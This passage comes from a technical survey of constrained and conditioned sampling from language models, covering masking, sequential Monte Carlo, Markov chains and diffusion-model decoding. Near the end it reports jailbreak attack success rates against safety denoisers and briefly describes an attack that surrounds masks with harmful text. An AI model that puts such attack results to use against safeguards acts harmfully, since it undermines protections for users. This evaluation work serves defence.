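| DExperts with a = 1 | h/(1 − h) | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Guidance with γ = 2 | h² | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Masking gives too little probability to the value of the first bit that is more likely to lead to success, while DExperts and strong guidance give it too much. As with diffusion models, the tilted distribution for a hard constraint equals p_S at every positive γ, so the error when γ ≠ 1 comes from the sampler, which here normalises at each step. At γ = 1 the method is the h-transform, and the normalising factors cancel across steps, but at other scales they leave a factor that varies between outputs.

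In practice, a further error arises because a model prompted to "be polite" does not necessarily assign text the same probabilities as the original model conditioned on politeness. At γ = 1, guidance for text samples from the prompted model, which may break the instruction. A real language model also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so neither method rules out an unwanted token at any finite strength unless the user adds a mask.

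### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's internal computation instead of directly editing its output probabilities. In a version Turner and colleagues described in 2023, the user runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. During generation, the sampler adds a multiple of this difference to the activations at a chosen layer, and the later layers compute next-token probabilities from the result.

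Activation steering specifies no constraint set or target distribution. Guidance with perfect components is exact at γ = 1, but the steering multiplier has no corresponding value, and users choose it by looking at the results.

Steering does not generally reproduce conditioning. In the simplest case, the sampler adds a fixed vector just before the final linear layer, which multiplies each token's probability by a fixed weight and renormalises. In the three-bit example, the correct weights for 0 and 1 are in the ratio 2 to 1 at the first bit and 1 to 1 after a 0, while after 01 only a 0 is allowed. No fixed pair of weights fits all three cases. A vector added at an earlier layer can have a different effect after each prefix, but nothing in the method makes that effect match h.

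Steering can still make wanted outputs more common. A user who needs valid outputs can add a mask or test the finished texts, but both steps would use the steered model's probabilities. Even exact conditioning would then return the steered model's distribution restricted to S, not p_S.

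## Which samplers recover a language model's conditional distribution?

A masked sampler already computes the numbers needed to undo its bias. To rescale the allowed tokens at step i, it adds up their probabilities, which gives α_i. Masking produces an output x with probability p(x)/(α₁ · … · α_n), so giving each sample the weight α₁ · … · α_n restores the correct proportions. In the three-bit example, where exactly one bit must be 1, this works as follows:

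| Output | Probability under masking | Weight | Product | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The products sum to 3/8, which is ρ, so the average weight also estimates how often the base model satisfies the constraint.

The corrected shares hold only for a large collection of weighted samples. If a user generates K masked outputs and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of picking 100 is 50% when K = 1, 41.7% when K = 2, 37.3% when K = 4 and 34.9% when K = 10. Most other corrections for language models are also exact only in a limit, so what they return when a run stops early matters.

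### Sequential Monte Carlo with masked proposals

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies the weights during generation. Each particle is a partial text. At every step, the sampler extends each particle with a token drawn from the masked distribution, multiplies the particle's weight by α, and resamples as in the diffusion case.

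Resampling can recover correct outputs that masked sampling rarely produces. In the earlier example of twenty fair bits, exactly one of which must be 1, a quarter of correct outputs have the 1 in the last five places. A set of 1,000 masked samples has only about a 3% chance of containing any of these outputs, and weights cannot correct for outputs that never appear. With resampling at every step, a particle with an early 1 loses half its weight at each later step, while a particle of all zeros keeps its full weight. After fifteen bits, about one particle in sixteen is still all zeros, which is the share needed for the 1 to fall in the last five places with the correct frequency.

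Lew and colleagues show the effect on text with the five-letter rule from the last section. After the prompt "The Fed says", masking ran into dead ends such as "mortg", while their sampler's output began "it will buy $100B in debt per month". They also tried a wide beam search, which looks for the single most probable valid text instead of sampling from the conditional distribution. It returned only "no", because the model gives that reply a probability of about 8 in a million, which is still higher than the probability of any particular long reply.

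Many useful checks are too slow to run on every possible next token. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, enforce the grammar by masking and apply the slower checks only to the token or line that the sampler has actually written. After each step the weight becomes

new weight = old weight · α · (check score of new text) / (check score of old text).

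A failed yes-or-no check sets the weight to zero. With ten particles, the average scores on four tasks were:

| Task | Base model | Masking | Masking with weights | Weights, slow checks and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| Molecule design | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Inferring a planner's goal | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Data science code | 0.213 | – | – | 0.407 |

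Much of the gain in the last column comes from the slow checks, which change the target by making S smaller. For the planning task, the check simulates the correct plan and tests whether the result fits the goal written so far. For data science, it runs the partial program on a supplied test case. Moving from masking to weighted masking adds only the correction for bias, which yields 3.8 points on database queries and no gain on the planning task. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that masking may distort code less than ordinary prose.

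They also measured closeness to the target on one typical problem from each task, using 100 runs per method. Without the weights, samples were significantly further from the target in all four tasks. Resampling brought samples closer in two tasks and made no significant difference in the other two.

The sampler converges to p_S as the number of particles grows. With few particles, the texts it returns are still valid if the final check is complete, but the run returns nothing if every particle fails. Without resampling, the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between p_S and the masked distribution. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, so most of the overhead comes from generating several texts instead of one.

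### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Masking requires a verdict on every token in the vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of these checks with adaptive weighted rejection sampling. At each step, their algorithm:

1. Draws a token from the model and checks it. If the token is invalid, the sampler removes it and draws again from the rest. The first valid token becomes the next token of the text.
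2. Continues drawing in the same way until it finds a valid token for a second time, which may be the same one.
3. Estimates α as (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

The chosen token has exactly the same distribution as under masking, and the estimate of α is unbiased. This is enough for sequential Monte Carlo, whose limit theorem still holds when independent, unbiased estimates replace the exact weights.

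In the PyTorch example from the last section, the model gave "rank" a probability of 99.59% after "matrix_". If "rank" is the only invalid token, α = 0.0041. Ordinary rejection sampling would need about 244 draws on average to find a valid token, while the adaptive version needs at most two. It usually rejects "rank" once and estimates α as 0.0041/2, or about 0.002. In the rare runs where the first draw is valid, the estimate is nearly always 0.5. The estimates average 0.0041, but a single one can be far too high, and this noise increases the number of particles needed.

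The sampler typically checked only two or three tokens per step. On a task that required strings to match complex patterns, it produced a string in 0.13 seconds, about 50 times faster than full masking (6.91 seconds), with no loss of accuracy.

Adding the weights and five particles gave these results:

| Task | Accuracy without weights | Accuracy with five particles | Seconds without weights | Seconds with five particles |
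|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 | 0.608 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 0.781 | 0.903 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Inferring a planner's goal | 0.180 | 0.528 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Molecule design | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Pattern matching | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The two tasks without a gain have checkers that accept a prefix only if some valid continuation exists. The checkers for the other tasks can accept a prefix that has no valid continuation, so part of the improvement on those tasks comes from dropping particles that can't be completed validly. For JSON, accuracy means that the document is valid, so with a score of 0.903, some runs still ended without a valid document.

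### Proposals that estimate h

Better proposals reduce the number of particles needed. Dang and colleagues estimate the success probability h with a hidden Markov model, a text generator that moves randomly among hidden states and emits a token from each. They train it on two million texts generated by the base model.

The advantage of this simpler model is that its own success probability can be computed exactly. The computation combines each hidden state with a state of the automaton that tracks the constraint. It starts at the last permitted token, where success is 1 or 0, and works backwards, setting each state's success probability to the average over the states that can follow it. This gives h for every prefix and remaining length, although only for the hidden Markov model. The language model then draws its next token from

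p(v)^w · p_HMM(v | prefix, success)^(1−w),

normalised, where w is a tuned setting. If the two models agreed perfectly, this would multiply p(v) by h^(1−w), so it would be exact at w = 0. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the errors that result from other values of w and from the imperfect hidden Markov model.

On a test of 1,000 function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking gave valid output 95.3% of the time with four particles and 95.4% with sixteen. Masking that accounted for the remaining length gave 100%, with or without the hidden Markov model. For database queries, the accuracy was:

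| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking with a length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With the hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

The most elaborate proposal, which uses a hidden Markov model, does worst with one particle, because there is nothing to resample and the errors in its estimate go uncorrected. With eight particles, it is only 0.1 points ahead of the much simpler length-aware mask. It slows generation by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, compared with 1.1 for the mask. Training the hidden Markov model takes about two to five hours on one graphics card, but it can then be reused for many constraints. The method handles only constraints that a finite automaton can express, which excludes brackets nested to unlimited depth.

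### Learned twists and a measurement of the error

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a neural network to estimate h instead. They call the estimate a twist function and write it as ψ. For a hard constraint, the best twist is h itself, up to a constant, and it satisfies

h(prefix) = sum over tokens v of p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v).

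Their contrastive training method raises ψ on prefixes of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes where the current ψ is too high. The sampler can then propose tokens in proportion to p(v | prefix) · ψ(prefix + v). FUDGE uses the same rule, but here the particle weights correct for errors in ψ, as in the diffusion case.

The target can also be a tilted distribution. Zhao and colleagues steered a pretrained model toward toxic text, which developers need when they search for a model's failures or train it to avoid them. They report that the method was effective for this, for writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and for filling gaps in text. The main drawback is that each new target requires its own training, which Loula and colleagues consider resource-intensive.

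Zhao and colleagues also provide a way to measure how far a sampler is from its target. It relies on the fact that the average weight is an unbiased estimate of ρ. The average of the estimate's logarithm is therefore at most log ρ, which gives a lower bound. To get an upper bound, they place one exact sample from the target among the particles and run the algorithm around it. The gap between the two bounds is at least

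KL(sampler‖target) + KL(target‖sampler),

so a small gap proves that the sampler is close to its target.

With a single masked sample in the three-bit example, the true value is log(3/8), or −0.981. The lower bound, the average of log(weight) under masking, is −1.040, and the upper bound, the same average under p_S, is −0.924, so the gap is 0.116. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to half the square root of the gap, which is 0.170, and the actual distance is 0.167.

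The upper bound is important because the lower bound can fail to detect a sampler that ignores part of S. In the four-output example from the first section, the sampler that always returns D has a KL divergence from the target of only log 5, or 1.61. The divergence in the other direction is infinite because the sampler never returns C. But computing the upper bound requires an exact sample, and rejection sampling takes 1/ρ draws on average to produce one. This is practical as an occasional test when ρ is one in a thousand, but not when it is one in a trillion.

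### Markov chains that stay inside the constraint

Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises a single text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked sample w, which is already valid. At each step, they keep part of the text, regenerate the rest with masking to get w′, and accept the new version with probability

min(1, [p(w′) · q(w | w′)] / [p(w) · q(w′ | w)]),

where q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. If the sampler rejects the new version, it keeps the old one. The unknown ρ cancels because it divides both p(w′) and p(w).

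Since every version is valid, the user can stop at any time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also prove that the total variation distance from p_S never increases and approaches zero, provided that the sampler sometimes regenerates the whole text. The Restart variant always regenerates the whole text, and its acceptance probability is the new weight divided by the old one, capped at 1. In the three-bit example, the chance of ending at 100 is 50% at the start, 37.5% after one step, 34.4% after two and 33.6% after three. The error shrinks by a factor of four at each step.

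Convergence can be much slower. A standard result for this kind of chain implies that the distance after k steps of Restart is at most (1 − ρ)^k, since no weight exceeds 1. This bound equals the probability that rejection sampling has no success in k draws. At ρ = 0.0001, it is 0.999 after ten steps. With twenty bits, Restart places the 1 in the second half of the string at most about 1% of the time after ten steps, although the correct share is 50%.

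In practice, ten steps often helped considerably. On 15 small problems that asked for logical formulas about program loops, Restart reduced the measured divergence by a factor of 5.07 on average compared with masking. A variant that cut the text at a random point reduced it by a factor of 2.11, and one that preferred to cut where the model was uncertain reduced it by a factor of 2.42. The measured divergence is from the base model and exceeds the divergence from p_S by log(1/ρ), so the error relative to p_S probably fell by larger factors.

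Their search for bugs in SQLite started from 100 generated files per method. It reached 28.26% of the program's branches with files generated by masking and 33.70% with files from the variant that targets uncertain places, whose samples were closer to p_S. Among the three variants, however, those with samples closer to p_S reached slightly fewer branches.

### Learning from dead ends and backing out of them

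ASAp, a sampler that Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses its earlier samples to refine its estimates of h. It starts by estimating h = 1 for every prefix not yet ruled out. Whenever it finds invalid continuations, it subtracts their probability from the estimate for every prefix that leads to them and uses the new estimates for the next sample. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this as sampling without replacement. Once ASAp has found every invalid continuation, its estimates equal h and its samples follow p_S exactly.

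Before that, the estimates can be badly unbalanced. In the three-bit example, if the first sample is 100, ASAp lowers its estimate of h after a first bit of 1 to the correct 1/4 but leaves its estimate after a first bit of 0 at 1, so the next sample is 100 with a probability of only 20%. If the first sample is 001 instead, ASAp lowers only its estimate after a first bit of 0, and the probability of 100 rises to 57%, which is further from the correct 33% than the probability under masking.

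Similarly, on the SQLite files, 100 ASAp samples had a higher measured divergence than masking did. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. It works well when a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid text, but the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The record of past errors also becomes slow to use. Özgü and colleagues report that, for a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample, while SHIM, which learns its correction in advance, took 3 to 4 seconds.

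AdapTrack, from Li and colleagues, uses the same kind of estimates but applies them to the text it is currently writing. In the PyTorch example, when it finds that "matrix_rank" is unavailable, its estimate of the correct probability for the earlier token "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack has already written "matrix", so it keeps the token with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses another. The overall chance of continuing with "matrix" then equals the new estimate.

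AdapTrack's theorem guarantees that every finished output is valid and that the sequences explored during the run have the correct relative probabilities. It does not cover unexplored sequences, whose estimates remain too high. Tracing the algorithm through the three-bit example gives 100 as the first output with probability 5/18, or 27.8%. This is too low, but closer to the correct 33.3% than masking's 50%. Later outputs become more accurate if the sampler keeps the information from earlier runs.

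Li and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, plus 100 for one more, and measured each sampler's divergence from the base model. The averages were 11.46 for masking, 11.90 for ASAp and 9.97 for AdapTrack. Each figure includes the same average of log(1/ρ), so only the differences between them are meaningful. AdapTrack's average divergence from p_S was about 1.5 lower than masking's, and ASAp's was about 0.4 higher.

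Backing out can also improve accuracy when a model assigns a higher probability to an outdated name than to the current one. In a synthetic test with functions that had moved within the TensorFlow library, it raised DeepSeek Coder's accuracy from 10.98% with masking to 50.60%. The sampler called the language model roughly 20% to 60% more often than masking did. Going back at most eight tokens preserved nearly all of the benefit, but the theorem no longer applies with a fixed limit.

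### Training a proposal and rejecting its failures

Kim and colleagues' paper on guaranteed generation introduces GUARD, which does most of its computation during training. GUARD trains a copy of the language model to approximate p_S, then draws from the copy until a text passes the test. The test is necessary because ordinary training never reduces the probability of an invalid text to exactly zero. The paper also proves that, unless P = NP, an efficient model that writes one token at a time cannot match p_S for every efficiently testable constraint.

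Let q be the trained copy, a the share of its texts that pass, and q_S the distribution of those texts. Kim and colleagues show that

KL(p_S‖q) = KL(p_S‖q_S) + log(1/a).

The left side measures how poorly the copy imitates the target. The right side splits this error into the distributional error of the accepted texts and the logarithm of the average number of draws. Neither term can exceed the total, so a copy that imitates the target closely guarantees both a small error in the accepted texts and few draws on average.

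In the four-output example, suppose that training gives A and B a probability of 0.1 each, C 0.6 and D 0.2. The acceptance rate rises from 20% to 80%. The accepted outputs are C with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25, instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2. The total error, KL(p_S‖q), is 0.230, of which 0.007 comes from the wrong proportions and 0.223 from rejections. A high acceptance rate alone is not enough, because a copy that always writes D would have a rate of 100% but an infinite KL(p_S‖q).

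Collecting valid examples from the base model is slow when ρ is small. Kim and colleagues therefore start with a prompt that states the constraint, which produces more valid texts, and then train the copy on its own samples as it improves. Texts from prompting alone tended to be less varied than texts from p_S. In their two experiments, where the base model satisfied the constraint less than 1% of the time, they report much faster sampling and a distribution close to the target.

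Running GUARD for longer does not make it exact, because every draw comes from the same imperfect copy. A Markov chain that used the copy's valid texts as proposals would converge to p_S, but Kim and colleagues found this very slow. Each step also requires sampling from the copy until it produces another valid text.

### What a short run returns

For these methods, a short run means few particles, few revision steps, or few earlier samples to learn from. The table assumes that the checker is correct and that every text can finish within the length limit.

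| Method | Valid output after a short run? | Distribution after a short run | Exact when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Yes, or none | Exactly p_S if it returns anything | At once |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, masked proposals | Yes, or none | Between masking and p_S in the three-bit example | Particles increase |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, hidden Markov model | Yes | Depends on the estimate of h | Particles increase |
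| Sequential Monte Carlo, learned twists | Yes, or none | Biased, but two-sided bounds can measure the error | Particles increase |
| Constrained Markov chain | Yes | Never further from p_S than masking | Steps increase |
| ASAp | Yes | Sometimes further from p_S than masking | It has found all dead ends |
| AdapTrack | None until the search ends, then yes | Biased toward unexplored texts | It has found all dead ends |
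| GUARD | None until a text passes, then yes | As good as the trained copy | The copy's valid texts follow p_S |

The best sampler depends on both the constraint and the budget. With a budget of four masked three-bit outputs, picking one by weight gives a total variation distance of 0.040, while three steps of Restart give 0.003. With twenty bits and 1,000 outputs, Restart almost never reaches the last five places, but sequential Monte Carlo fills them in roughly the correct proportions. Sequential Monte Carlo does better here because it resamples partial texts, which Restart cannot do.

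## What changes in language models that generate by diffusion?

Diffusion language models use masked diffusion, which starts with every token masked and fills many positions at once. At each step, the network reads the whole text, including any tokens to the right of a gap, and gives each masked position its own probability distribution over tokens. The sampler draws a token for each position separately, keeps some of them and masks the rest again. Checking tokens from left to right no longer works, because the sampler draws a token and its neighbours at the same time. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point is acceptable in either place, but separate draws can produce "..".

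### Exact sampling within one step

Dang and Ermon solve this problem for any constraint that a finite automaton can check. At each step, their sampler draws a complete text x from a distribution proportional to

p_1(x_1) · p_2(x_2) · … · p_L(x_L) · 1[x in S],

where p_i is the network's current prediction for position i and L is the length of the text. The sampler then keeps the tokens at some positions and masks the rest. The kept tokens always come from a valid text, so a valid completion always exists, and the finished text lies in S.

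The draw is feasible because the automaton's state contains everything about the left part of a text that matters for the right part. The sampler first calculates the probability, under the predictions, of moving from each state to each other state over stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more tokens. It then draws the state at the middle of the text. Once the states at both ends of each half are known, the halves are independent, so the sampler can split them further in parallel until only single tokens remain.

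For example, suppose a text has four bits, exactly one of which must be 1, and the network gives each bit an equal chance of being 0 or 1. The state is the number of 1s so far. Two valid texts have their 1 in the first half and two have it in the second, so the middle state is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The sampler produces each valid text with probability 1/4, while left-to-right masking would produce 1000 half the time.

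The proof that the draw is exact follows the same recursion. Between two known states, the sampler can list the probability of every token and draw from the list exactly. If it can draw both halves exactly given the middle state, it can draw the whole text exactly. For 256 tokens, this takes 8 rounds of halving instead of 256 consecutive draws. On a function-calling test, the method took 4% longer than unconstrained generation, while a version that worked through the text from one end took 114% longer.

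The proof needs a deterministic automaton, in which each text follows only one path. Such an automaton would be too large for database queries, so Dang and Ermon used a nondeterministic one. A valid text with two accepting paths then receives twice the weight it should.

They tested the method on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, two open diffusion language models. These are the results for Dream when it draws tokens at random from its predictions:

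| Task | Meets the constraint without help | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| Function calls in Python | 4.4% | 2.8% | 67.8% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 7.6% | 4.7% | 91.9% |
| Reaching a target number | 35.2% | 35.2% | 100% |
| Database queries | 19.3% | 15.5% | 52.1% |
| School mathematics | 54.6% | 15.0% | 38.0% |

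The automaton accepts only correct solutions, so the constraint itself guarantees the perfect score on the number task. The gains are also much smaller when the sampler takes the most probable tokens instead of drawing at random. Accuracy then rises from 63.9% to 71.5% for function calls in JSON and from 52.7% to 53.0% for database queries.

### Exact for which distribution?

Suppose the true text is equally likely to be AA or BB, and both positions are masked. The correct prediction for each position gives A and B equal probability, but separate predictions cannot represent the requirement that the two letters match. Suppose also that a constraint allows only AA and AB.

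| Text | True distribution | Separate predictions | Separate predictions, restricted to S | True distribution, restricted to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AB | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Dang and Ermon's sampler draws from the fourth column, which is the exact answer for the separate predictions. However, half of its outputs are a text that never occurs in the true distribution.

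If the model fills both positions in one step, the error comes from the base model, which generates AB a quarter of the time even without a constraint. *DOS* (2026) describes this mismatch and tries to avoid it by choosing which positions to fill together based on how they depend on the text and on each other.

Filling one position at a time removes the base model's error. With perfect predictions, the model then writes only AA or BB, so p_S gives all its probability to AA. But the constrained sampler can still write AB. If it fills the second position first, it picks A or B with equal probability, because the constraint allows both AA and AB. After a B, the network predicts another B for the first position, but the constraint requires an A. A real network gives that A a small positive probability, so the sampler writes AB.

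The sampler uses the wrong success probability h because it assumes that the network's other predictions will stay the same after it fills a position. This gives h = 1/2 for both choices. The true values are 1 after an A and 0 after a B, because the network updates its prediction for the first position. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) shows that this bias occurs in general, so sampling exactly at each step does not reproduce the unconstrained sampler's distribution conditioned on success. Unlike token masking, this sampler accounts for h, but its h is exact only for the current predictions.

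The order in which the sampler fills positions can reduce the error. Dang and Ermon choose which tokens to keep by their probability under the constraint. In the example, the first letter is certain to be A, so the sampler fills it first, and the network then correctly predicts a second A. On Python function calls, Dream's accuracy was 69.7% with this rule and 61.5% when the order came from the unconstrained predictions. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling from the model's full output distribution restricted to S is intractable, and they use exact steps instead.

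### The most probable text

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, also uses a finite automaton but does not sample. For each position and state, it records the most probable sequence of tokens that leads there. At the end of a block of text, it returns the most probable sequence that can still become valid.

Suresh and colleagues prove that their method finds the most probable valid text under the separate predictions. They call the method "distribution-preserving", but if the correct probabilities were 0.8 for one valid text and 0.2 for another, it would always return the first. When text is generated in several blocks, choosing the most probable option for each block also may not give the most probable whole text.

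This is often good enough for a user who wants one answer. On a set of symbolic mathematics problems, 35% of LLaDA-8B-Instruct's answers had valid syntax and 19% were correct without constraints. Masking from left to right raised these figures to 98% and 27%, and DINGO raised them to 100% and 32%. On a JSON task, 85% of Dream-7B-Instruct's outputs matched the required schema without constraints, compared with 30% with masking and 100% with DINGO. Suresh and colleagues suggest that masking often produced the beginning of a valid document but not a complete one.

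### Grammars with nested structure

A finite automaton cannot check brackets nested to unlimited depth, which most programming languages allow. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, handle these languages by testing each token the model proposes. Their method builds the set of all texts that contain the tokens written so far, with anything in the gaps, and checks whether any of those texts fits the grammar. If none does, it rejects the token and the model proposes another. After 100 rejections, it stops taking tokens from the model and fills the gaps with some valid completion.

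This test checks whether a completion exists, but not how likely the model is to write it. Accepting tokens this way therefore introduces the same kind of bias as token masking, and the fallback largely ignores the model's probabilities. With DreamCoder 7B, a model trained for code, the share of C++ programs with valid syntax rose from 11.0% to 19.0% with the tests alone and to 99.2% with the fallback. The share that worked rose only from 3.7% to 4.9% and 5.2%, respectively, so nearly all the extra valid programs were wrong.

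The test also assumes that a gap can hold any number of tokens. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. If a C++ loop begins with "for (", one masked position and then ")", the test accepts the closing bracket even though no valid completion exists. The brackets must contain at least two semicolons, which normally take two tokens.

Their method fills the gaps with ten samples from the model's own predictions and accepts the token if at least one of the resulting texts can continue to a valid program. It can reject a good token if all ten samples fail. In a trial with partly masked programs that had valid completions, the ten samples included a valid completion 98.1% of the time for Dream and 97.3% for LLaDA. With Dream, 76.2% of C++ programs had valid syntax without constraints, 87.6% with the method of Mündler and colleagues and 96.0% with that of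 Zhang and colleagues.

Other constraints link distant positions. In Sudoku, a digit affects its whole row, column and box, and an automaton that tracked all of this would be exponentially larger. Dang and Ermon therefore enforced only the format and the digits already given. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026) represents such rules as a graph that connects the positions they involve. The computation required grows exponentially with the graph's "induced width", roughly the number of positions that must be handled together. If this is too large, the method rejects the task before generating anything, so a lack of time never causes it to return invalid text.

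### From valid syntax to harmful meaning

All these methods need a constraint that a program can check exactly. An output can satisfy the constraint and still be wrong. Dream, running under Dang and Ermon's constraint, was asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode and chose a high wind speed, which the schema allowed, but the reference answer was medium. Dang and Ermon also warn that their method could help produce well-formed but malicious function calls. Suresh and colleagues note that toxicity cannot be expressed as a formal language.

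Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, address harmful meaning by adapting the Safe Denoiser, which steers images away from a set of unsafe examples. For text, the identity based on the odds of an unsafe outcome applies to each position's token probabilities:

p_safe = p + odds · (p − p_unsafe).

The working method changes almost every part of this formula:

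- It estimates p_unsafe from 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts, weighted by their similarity to the current text. The exact weight of an example is zero if it disagrees with even one token already written. All the examples would soon have zero weight, so the method tolerates disagreements.
- Like the image version, it replaces the odds with the average similarity times a tuned constant and applies the correction only early in generation, here for the first quarter of the steps in the main tests.
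- It estimates p_unsafe without the user's prompt, so that one set of examples works for every prompt.
- It makes the correction to the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives each token a weight of p · (p/p_unsafe)^β, where β takes the place of the odds.

The last change replaces exact conditioning with a tilt, so a word that exact conditioning would rule out can keep some probability. Suppose that the odds are 1 and that a word appears at some position in 40% of the unsafe texts but in none of the safe ones. The model then gives it a probability of 0.2. The exact formula reduces this to 0.2 + 1 · (0.2 − 0.4) = 0. The logarithmic version, with β = 1 and only one alternative word, reduces it to about 0.09.

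Even the exact formula would not guarantee a safe text when the model fills several positions at once. If the only safe texts are AA and BB, the correct safe prediction gives A and B equal chances at each position, and separate draws still produce AB or BA half the time. Dang and Ermon's method avoids this by drawing all the positions jointly, which is possible only because an automaton defines which combinations are valid.

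The Safety-Aware Denoiser had a moderate measured effect. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, it reduced the share of outputs classified as unsafe from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a smaller diffusion model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA-8B-Base. With LLaDA-1.5, the success rate of one attack designed for diffusion models fell from 43.6% to 29.0%. The success rate of another attack, which surrounds the masks with harmful text, fell only from 64.3% to 62.8%.

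Refusal rates can be used to check whether outputs follow p_S. If refusals count as safe, conditioning on safety cannot make them less common. LLaDA-8B-Instruct refused 87.4% of ordinary jailbreak prompts, and the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time. With the Safety-Aware Denoiser, the attack success rate was almost the same, at 4.2%, but the refusal rate fell to 6.6%, so the outputs are very far from p_S. Yusuf and colleagues describe the method as an approximation and "not a safety certificate".

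### Correcting only the risky positions

SADDER, a follow-up to the Safety-Aware Denoiser, applies the correction only at positions that look risky. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) average the network's internal activations separately over harmful and safe responses. During generation, SADDER corrects a position if its activation is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one.

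The paper proves that the correction at a position is exact if its strength equals the odds that the position is unsafe and the measure of what counts as unsafe there is perfect. But each position then has its own target distribution, and these targets agree with a single distribution over whole texts only under further conditions. The paper acknowledges that the activation test replaces the true odds without formal guarantees, and that the original method's implementation has no theoretical safety guarantee either.

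The table shows the share of LLaDA-8B-Base's outputs on two sets of prompts that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. "Best of eight" generates eight texts and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | Network evaluations per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 38.6% | 38.6% | 32 |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 32.4% | 27.1% | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 29.9% | 32 |
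| Best of eight | 19.0% | 18.6% | 256 |

With LLaDA, SADDER is safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on the other. With Dream, the original had the lower unsafe rate on both. SADDER has a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, where it disturbs the text less. The perplexity of LLaDA's outputs on these prompts, a measure of how improbable they are under another language model, was 17.5 without a safety method, 30.0 with the original and 18.4 with SADDER.

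Selecting one of eight texts works better than either method on these prompts, but requires eight times as many network evaluations. If each text independently had a 38.6% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe only about once in 2,000 attempts. Selection leaves far more unsafe outputs than that, so either some prompts produce unsafe text almost every time, or the reward model often gives the highest score to a text that the safety classifier rejects.

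## How much computation does a principled sampler need?

Sequential Monte Carlo converges to p_S as the number of particles grows, but the limit theorem does not give a sufficient number. Suppose ρ = 0.001 and nothing in a partial sample helps predict whether it will succeed. Every particle then has h = 0.001 until the last step, so the weights stay equal and resampling does not help. A run with 32 particles is equivalent to 32 independent draws and contains a valid sample with probability 1 − 0.999^32, or about 3.2%.

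Suppose instead that a sample must pass three checkpoints during generation, and that one in ten of the particles reaching each checkpoint passes it. ρ is still 0.001, but the sampler can drop the particles that fail at each checkpoint and copy the rest until it has a full set again.

| Particles | Runs with a valid sample, no early signal | Runs with a valid sample, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
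| 8 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 90% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 99.6% |

The same limit theorem applies to both columns. How well a run with 8 or 64 particles works depends on how early the sampler can distinguish good particles from bad ones.

### Weight collapse and lost ancestors

Weights can also fail gradually. Suppose that each step multiplies every particle's weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. After 20 steps without resampling, a few particles hold most of the total weight. This is weight collapse, and the usual measure of it is the effective sample size,

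ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

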